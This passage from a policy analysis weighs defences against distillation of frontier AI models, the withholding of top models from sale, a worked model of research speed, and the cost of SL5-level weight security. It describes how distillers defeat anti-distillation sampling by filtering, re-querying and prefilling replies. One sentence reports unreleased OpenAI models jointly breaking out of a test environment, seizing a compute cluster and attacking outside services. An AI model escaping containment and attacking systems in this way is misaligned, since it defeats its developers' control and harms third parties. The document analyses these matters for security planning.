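A larger γ makes the released answer more like the proxy's. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the teacher gives the better one a probability of 0.8 while the proxy gives it 0.3. With γ at 0.65, the paper's setting for GSM8K, the better token's probability falls to 0.48. The method hides the teacher's skill by making it write more like a weaker model, which also makes the answers worse for customers.

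They tested both defences against two kinds of student. An ordinary student gave every answer equal weight. A selective student gave more weight to the answers that seemed most likely to improve its score on other problems. It could largely ignore an answer that had degenerated into repeating the word "raiding", for instance. The results for GSM8K were:

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Ordinary student | Selective student | Time to write an answer |
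|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's score by five points. It lowers the ordinary student's score by 23 points but the selective student's by only about five, so it seems worthwhile only against the ordinary student. The pattern was the same on MATH, though the differences were smaller. Each defence cut the ordinary student's score from 15% to 9%, but the selective student still reached 13%.

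Honest customers would get a slower model that makes more mistakes. Its reasoning would also be harder to check, especially with antidistillation sampling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated fewer traces as clear with that method than with Product-of-Experts. A rival could be a stronger opponent than the selective student, which only reweights answers it already has, because the rival could also ask again or choose better questions.

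### How strong a distiller to assume

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether such a defence works without saying whom it is supposed to stop. They describe a distiller by three things:

- **Query budget:** how many requests the distiller can send.
- **Data budget:** how many different prompts it has. Good prompts can be harder to get than more requests.
- **Interface:** what the API lets a customer send, what the provider does to the answer, and what comes back. Token probabilities and summaries of reasoning belong here.

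Earlier studies usually set the first two equal. The distiller asked each question once and trained on the answers without cleaning them.

In its original evaluation, antidistillation sampling cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Libon and colleagues tested the defence at five strengths, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy on GSM8K, against a distiller with 5,231 prompts. Deleting repeated passages from the answers, which needs no extra requests, restored much of the accuracy the student had lost. When the distiller could also send twice as many requests as it had prompts, and so ask again after a wrong answer, the three weakest versions of the defence had almost no effect.

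The distiller did better still when it could write the first words of the model's reply, as some APIs allow. With that option and a larger query budget, the student recovered almost fully at all five strengths. DeepSeek's API offers the option, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Honest customers had used it to keep answers in a consistent format.

Libon and colleagues also argue that the more often a defence makes the teacher wrong, the more requests the developer has to allow. Honest customers need to ask again when an answer is wrong, and the developer can hardly forbid this, so it must allow distillers the same number of requests. With that allowance, the student recovered nearly everything even when the defence was strong.

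The Chinese companies' alleged campaigns were much more like the stronger attackers in this study than the distiller that sends each prompt only once. They involved millions of exchanges, and a company that trains its own models can easily filter text. A defence that has only beaten the single-request distiller should therefore get little credit.

### Giving different accounts related answers

Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) avoids the trade-off by taking each answer from the unaltered model but giving related answers to accounts that ask similar questions.

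A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. LADS chooses the seed as follows:

1. The provider sorts each request into a group of requests with similar meanings.
2. It counts how many times this account has asked something from that group.
3. It derives the seed from the group and the count, using a secret rule, and the model answers normally.

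A customer who asks the same question three times gets three independent answers, as before. But if 50 accounts each ask it once, all 50 get the same answer, and closely related questions get closely related answers. So a distiller that spreads its requests over many accounts collects many near-duplicates.

Diao and colleagues analyse the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new material. With *K* accounts that each send *T* requests, the upper limit on this gap normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*KT*). If all accounts shared every seed and asked the same thing, the limit would shrink only in proportion to 1/√*T*, so for 50 accounts it would be about seven times as large. In the realistic case, the number of groups that the distiller's questions fall into replaces *K*. LADS therefore works best when a distiller has many more accounts than kinds of question.

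They tested it with Qwen3.5-397B as the teacher. The figures are scores on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test:

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% |
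| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% |

LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the gain from distillation, with the largest reduction in coding, and it has no downside for a customer with one account. Most of the gain remained, even though the experiment favoured the defence because the distiller asked ten versions of every question, and similar versions shared a seed 70% of the time.

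A distiller could avoid much of the effect by asking more varied questions, or by sending all the versions of a question from one account. Alibaba's alleged campaign used 25,000 accounts, so under the theory Anthropic would be sure to benefit only if the requests fell into far fewer than 25,000 groups. Research requests would probably fall into more groups, because each one contains a different mixture of code, logs and earlier results. Some honest users, such as universities that test a model from many accounts, would also get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

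### Marking answers

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's text that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, so someone with the key can be fairly sure it came from the model.

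A watermark can survive distillation. Diao and colleagues describe work by Sander and others, who called watermarks "radioactive" because a student model trained on marked text picks up traces of the mark. A statistical test can detect these traces even if only a small fraction of the student's training text was marked.

This gives the developer evidence, but only after the rival has trained its student model. The evidence may also be ambiguous, because marked text that ordinary customers post online could end up in the training data of a company that never opened an account. American law currently gives a developer few ways to act on such evidence, especially against a company in China.

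A good watermark has very little effect on honest customers, though most designs slightly change the model's choice of words. Code is harder to mark than prose because there is often only one correct next token. A developer can test a rival's student model for the watermark if the rival sells or publishes it, but a rival that built an automated researcher for its own laboratory would have no reason to let anyone else see its output.

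### Secretly altering answers for suspected distillers

A developer that could identify distillers could alter only their answers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that AI companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make distillation campaigns less effective. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want companies to do this when they are highly confident that a request is malicious, and without telling the user.

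*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes one way to make a model's answers less useful for distillation. The developer first has the model answer a set of prompts both normally and in an unhelpful style, and records the average difference in its internal activity. When a detector flags a user, software adds that difference to the model's internal activity as it writes. The unhelpful styles include dense jargon, irrelevant digressions and wrong turns that the model later corrects. The style changes from request to request, which makes it harder for the distiller to filter out.

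Ngo and Chattopadhyay used Google's Gemma 3 12B as the teacher and report that students consistently learned less, while the teacher's answers mostly stayed correct. This is compatible with Jiang's finding that paraphrasing has no effect, because a paraphrase keeps the steps of an argument, whereas digressions and wrong turns change them. A distiller could still pay to have another model tidy up the answers, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay present the method as a way to raise the distiller's costs.

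The best argument for altering answers secretly is that bans are easy to get around. A reseller replaces a closed account within hours, but a distiller that doesn't notice altered answers may spend weeks training on them. Large distillers do check for them, however. The agencies themselves warn that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures.

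Honest customers whom the detector flags by mistake are the least likely to notice that their answers are worse. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that a detector exists and do not examine its accuracy, but the value of the approach depends on that accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 22,500 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. Those honest customers would not know they were getting worse answers, so they would have no reason to complain. Resellers also mix distillation with other people's requests, so even a correctly flagged account may serve users who are not distilling.

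The angry response to Anthropic's hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 is a warning of how honest customers might react.

A misidentified customer who gets a rambling but correct answer loses some time, while one who gets a wrong answer might put faulty code into a product. The agencies' advice is therefore defensible for changes of style, provided the developer has strong evidence, such as thousands of matching prompts from linked accounts. It is much harder to defend for changes of substance, because the developer could close the account instead, and an honest customer would then at least know to appeal.

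### What a research assistant cannot withhold

Most of these restrictions work worst on the material an automated researcher produces. None of Jiang's nine defences lowered a student's coding score by more than 3%. Jiang suggests this is because a program already contains the reasoning behind it, so a student can learn the method by imitating the code. LADS did reduce what a student learned about coding, while leaving each answer as good as before.

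An agent's actions are equally hard to hide. Its commands and edits have to run on the customer's computers, so the developer must send them complete. Kopiczko and colleagues' small student model learned from such actions alone. A developer can hide why its agent chose one experiment over another, and that judgement may be the hardest part of research to distil. But an engineer will want to know the reason before running an experiment that takes 1,000 chip-hours.

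Wrong answers would do more damage to research than to distillation. At the lowest rate of wrong answers that Jiang tested, 5%, the student model lost about one point in mathematics and nothing in coding. At the same rate, a customer whose project depended on 20 answers would have a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) that all of them were correct.

A rival that rents the model for research needs working programs and correct findings. The developer has to supply these to every paying customer, because they are what it sells. The rival doesn't need the model's token probabilities or its full reasoning, and it can still run code that carries a watermark.

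## How the comparison changes when the best model is not sold

A developer that doesn't want to supply its rivals with a research assistant can keep its best model off the market. Rivals can then rent or distil only a weaker model, but they can still try to steal the best one.

### Public, restricted and internal models

A model can be on general sale, open only to selected customers, or used only by its developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls the first two external deployment and the third internal deployment.

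A rival can rent or distil a model on general sale, under its own name or through a reseller. If only selected customers have access, the rival needs help from one of them or a stolen password. The developer can also watch a short list of known organisations much more closely than millions of accounts, so a campaign on the scale of Alibaba's would be hard to hide. If only staff can use the model, a rival has to break in even to query it.

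Such access is still possible. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Anyone who found a leak like that could run the models on the developer's own chips, without taking any weights, until the developer noticed.

### How far ahead internal models have been

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, the company already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya wrote that the public would have to wait months for that model. They describe such delays as normal, because developers spend months testing and refining a model before release. According to CSET, researchers at the leading companies often start working with new models before the public can.

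In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. General customers first got a model of that class about two months later, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Anthropic limited Fable's help with AI development, so the gap in research use was longer than the time between the two launches.

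Outsiders learned something about OpenAI's unreleased models from an accident. IFP reports that in July several of these models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face.

In the most recent case, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers were not good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring, and it will experiment with waiting two weeks before using new frontier models to train future ones. A thief would have no reason to take either precaution, and could put a stolen model to work while the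 developer was still testing it.

These cases show how long customers waited, but not how much better the internal models were at AI research. No company regularly publishes that comparison. CSET thinks the gap may grow if AI speeds up research, since a developer would then make more progress during each month of testing.

### Reasons to sell and reasons to withhold

The main reason to sell is money. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of training a frontier model at close to $1 billion in 2025, and a developer that sells nothing has to find that sum elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to act on its mission. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay. Investors therefore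 did not seem alarmed by the latest sacrifice, but one day's share price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

Anthropic's stated reason for its pause was misuse by customers. Competition gives a developer another reason not to sell its best model, because rivals could buy the tool that speeds up the developer's own research. Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise run research agents.

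Stix and colleagues predicted in April 2025 that such incentives would lead companies to scale back external deployment, and that some systems might never be released. The leading companies still sell their main products. The restricted release of Mythos and the November pause are steps in the predicted direction, but Anthropic justified both on safety grounds.

Withholding the best model slows rivals only while no other company sells an equally good one, and the same is true of Anthropic's limit on Fable. If another company does sell one, the developer gives up revenue without slowing its rivals.

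### What still reaches rivals

Some of what a withheld model produces still reaches outsiders. Developers publish some of their methods, and Amodei wants other companies to adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques. Employees also take what they know to new jobs. RAND points out that research know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, which makes it much harder to contain than weights.

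A company's products also carry some of the benefit of its internal AI tools. An employee of a frontier company told CSET's workshop that he had used such tools to create around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Anyone who rents a model trained in those environments, including a rival, benefits from the tools without using them.

A developer might also distil its withheld model into a smaller one and sell that, and a rival could then distil the smaller model. The losses from the two rounds of distillation would compound. If each round kept 80% of the teacher's research ability (an invented figure), the rival's model would have 64% of the original's.

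The rival gets all this late, and may be able to get some things only by stealing them. Delaney and Acharya describe "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and reserved for its own engineers. It is a real example of roughly the kind of product that Banerjee thought might reveal its developer's secrets.

### A worked comparison

A simple model of research makes it easier to see when theft matters. Let *L* be research labour, from people and AI together, and *K* experiment compute:

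`research speed = √(L × K)`

Doubling either one alone makes research about 41% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. The formula assumes that extra researchers help less and less if they share the same chips.

Suppose the developer's people supply 1 unit of labour and its AI supplies 15, and set its experiment compute at 1. Its speed is √(16 × 1) = 4, four times what its people would manage alone. For the rival, the comparison rests on these assumptions:

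- Its own researchers also supply 1 unit of labour.
- Its inference and experiment compute are smaller than the developer's by the same factor. With a tenth of the compute, a stolen copy supplies a tenth of the AI labour, or 1.5 units.
- A distilled copy of the best model does half as much work per unit of compute as the original.
- A weaker public model, rented on the provider's chips, adds 2 units. Running more copies of it, or distilling it, adds nothing further, because the model can't do the harder parts of the work.
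- The rival can afford any of these.

| What the rival uses | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed with equal compute | Possible if the developer withholds its best model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Distilled copy of the best model | 0.42 | 2.9 | No |
| Stolen weights of the best model | 0.50 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Weaker public model, rented | 0.55 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Best model, rented without limit | 1.26 | 4.0 | No |

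For a rival with a tenth of the compute, stealing the best model is slightly worse than renting the weaker one, because the stolen copy has to run on the rival's few chips. If the rival did both, its labour would be 4.5 and its speed 0.67, about a fifth faster than renting alone. Losing the chance to rent the best model would slow the rival much more than the theft would speed it up, since its speed would fall from 1.26 to 0.55.

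With equal compute, theft is very valuable if the developer withholds its best model. The rival works 4.0 times as fast with the stolen weights as it would without AI, and 1.7 times as fast with the best model it can rent. A year of research without AI would therefore take three months with the stolen model and about seven with the rented one. Theft saves nine months (*S*) and renting saves about five (*B*), so securing the weights delays the rival by about four months. If the best model were on sale, the rival could save the same nine months by renting it, and securing the weights would not delay it.

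Stealing the best model gives a rival more speed than renting the weaker one once 1 + 15*K* is greater than 3, which happens when the rival has more than about 13% of the developer's compute. A rival with half the developer's compute, like DeepCent in *AI 2027*, would work at a speed of 2.1 with the stolen weights and 1.2 with the weaker rental. A thief with more compute can run more copies of the stolen model and test more of the ideas they produce.

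The formula may give labour too much weight. If experiments limit progress more than labour does, a better formula might be `L^0.3 × K^0.7`. The developer and a thief with equal compute would then both have a speed of 2.3, against 1.4 for a rival renting the weaker model. Theft would make the rival 65% faster than renting, compared with 131% under the first formula. The 13% threshold would stay the same, because it depends only on labour. For a rival with a tenth of the compute, even unlimited use of the best model would give a speed of only 0.46, less than half the speed of the developer's people without AI.

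All these inputs are invented, so the order of the results matters more than their size. The comparison also covers a single moment, so it leaves out the time a thief needs to get the model running and the release of the developer's next model, which would make the stolen one less useful.

### Which protection should come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who took part in CSET's workshop, would protect the weights first. Once AI makes AI research ten times as fast, he wants developers to have SL5 protection against theft of the weights. Soon afterwards, he wants the same level of protection against theft of research secrets and against unauthorised use of the model on the developer's own computers. His standard is that a top-priority Chinese operation to steal the weights should have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. He thinks companies are not on track to meet it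 and expects a huge scramble.

Greenblatt also notes that "ten times" could refer to progress or only to labour, and the difference is large. In the worked comparison, AI multiplies the developer's labour by 16 but its speed of progress only by four, and a tenfold speed-up would take 100 units of labour. He accepts that fully state-proof security may not be the most important thing if other bottlenecks hold back progress, though he would still want SL5.

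His third concern, unauthorised use, matters especially when the rival has few chips. Such a rival gains little by stealing the weights, but if it could secretly run the model on the developer's computers, it would also be using the developer's chips. At the extreme it would match the 1.26 in the table, but the developer would probably notice long before the rival had used that much computing power.

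A commenter with experience of formal security work told Greenblatt that his standard was unattainable. SL5 is meant to stop attackers with roughly the ability of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The commenter doubted that anyone could protect a file in daily use from such attackers for two years. He expected companies to refuse the necessary isolation and adopt an inadequate substitute. He would rather prepare for the consequences of a theft, but he doubted companies would do that either.

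Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* rejects this kind of pessimism, at least for weights. He agrees that stopping sophisticated states is very hard, since they have enormous resources and need to succeed only once, but he considers weights a good target for protection. One practical reason to agree with him is that a developer can keep its weights in a few guarded places and nobody can memorise them, whereas an employee can remember a research idea and leave with it.

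IFP wants protection against both theft and distillation, along with tighter chip controls. It estimates that such policies might, in the best case, extend the American lead over China to more than two years. The worked comparison supports combining them, because chip controls limit how many chips a thief has, and stolen weights are worth least to a thief with few chips (the left side of the table).

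The worked comparison also supports Banerjee's point that stolen weights are worth little when free models are nearly as good. If the rival's best alternative model gave it 12 units of labour instead of 3, its speed with equal compute would be 3.5, and stealing the weights would make it only about 15% faster.

However, a withheld model is further ahead than the usual estimates of the lag suggest. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to widely deploy a model with Mythos's capabilities by the end of 2026, about eight months after Anthropic first let selected organisations use it. If that is typical, a model stolen at the start of a restricted release would stay ahead for most of a year, long enough to justify a serious effort to steal it. A short lag is therefore a better argument against stealing models on sale than against stealing internal ones.

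### What strong security would cost

RAND estimates that a full-scale secure facility would cost $277–345 million, which is small compared with the cost of ordinary AI data centres. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion and a one-gigawatt campus about $41 billion.

But RAND's facility is also much smaller. At $41 million a megawatt, the same money would buy only seven or eight megawatts of ordinary data centre, even if the security cost nothing. (This assumes RAND's estimate includes the chips.) Such a facility could protect a sensitive model and run it for a limited number of users, but it could not house a leading developer's whole research operation. If SL5 added 10% (another invented figure) to the cost of a one-gigawatt campus, the developer would pay an extra $4.1 billion.

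RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes data centers that keep each part of the system strictly separate and use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. RAND believes developers could build them now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses.

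AI research is one of the harder uses to secure. Research agents constantly exchange code and results with the computers that run their experiments, and their developer wants to update them often. An inference facility also protects a model only after training, so a thief could copy the weights from the training cluster first. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that frontier development needs security standards designed for its particular uses that are easy to update and reduce productivity as little as possible.

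That burden could outweigh the expense of the building. Delaney and Acharya warn that isolated networks could slow development and put off talented recruits, and they consider SL5 too expensive for any single company. Yet a moderate slowdown may be worth accepting. Suppose security slowed the developer in the worked comparison by 10%, from 4 to 3.6. An equally equipped rival would work at 4.0 after a theft and 1.7 without one. If the developer wants the largest possible lead in speed, security that always works is worth the slowdown once the chance of theft exceeds about 18%. Against a rival with a tenth of the compute, the same security would reduce the developer's speed by 0.4 and the rival's by at most about 0.1.

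In 2025 Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with SL2, and IFP writes that no commercial AI data centre is close to SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, and the support they all need. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that waiting would raise the price, because security features are simpler and cheaper to build in from the start and companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate.

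### How closing one route affects the others

Withholding a model and securing its weights depend on each other when the rival has plenty of compute. The figures below are the best speed that a rival with equal compute could reach by any one route in the worked comparison:

| | Rival can steal the weights | Weights are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on sale | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Best model withheld | 4.0 | 1.7 |

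To hold back a rival, a developer has to both secure the weights and withhold the model from sale. If it spends billions on security but sells the model without restriction, it protects only its revenue and its safeguards. If it gives up the revenue but leaves the weights exposed, the rival can steal them instead. Against a rival with a tenth of the compute, however, withholding the model provides nearly all the benefit, and securing the weights adds little.

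Blocking distillation can also make theft more attractive. In the earlier invented example, distillation saved a rival 1.8 months on average, and attempted theft saved 0.5 months. If better account checks cut distillation's chance of success from 90% to 20%, it would save only 0.4 months, slightly less than attempted theft. A rival with limited money and staff would then do better to attempt theft.

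A longer American lead would make theft more tempting. By the earlier calculation, a stolen model that doubles the speed of a rival's research saves the rival four months if the lead is eight months. If stopping distillation extended the lead to 15 months, as the industry estimate implies, the same theft would save seven and a half months.

Securing the weights probably shifts less effort from theft to renting and distillation than withholding the model shifts from distillation to theft. Renting and distilling are cheap, and several Chinese companies are already accused of distilling as much as they can without being stopped, so a failed theft would free up little extra effort for either. The shift from distillation to theft may also be smaller than calculated, because a state's hackers can work at the same time as an AI company's engineers.

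The order in which a developer introduces these protections still matters. In his announcement, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic has models better protected from customers than before, which makes them more attractive to steal. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company postponed training its next model partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights". Improving security first makes sense for the next model, because its weights cannot be stolen before they exist. But the models whose release Anthropic has paused already exist, and their weights depend on its current security.
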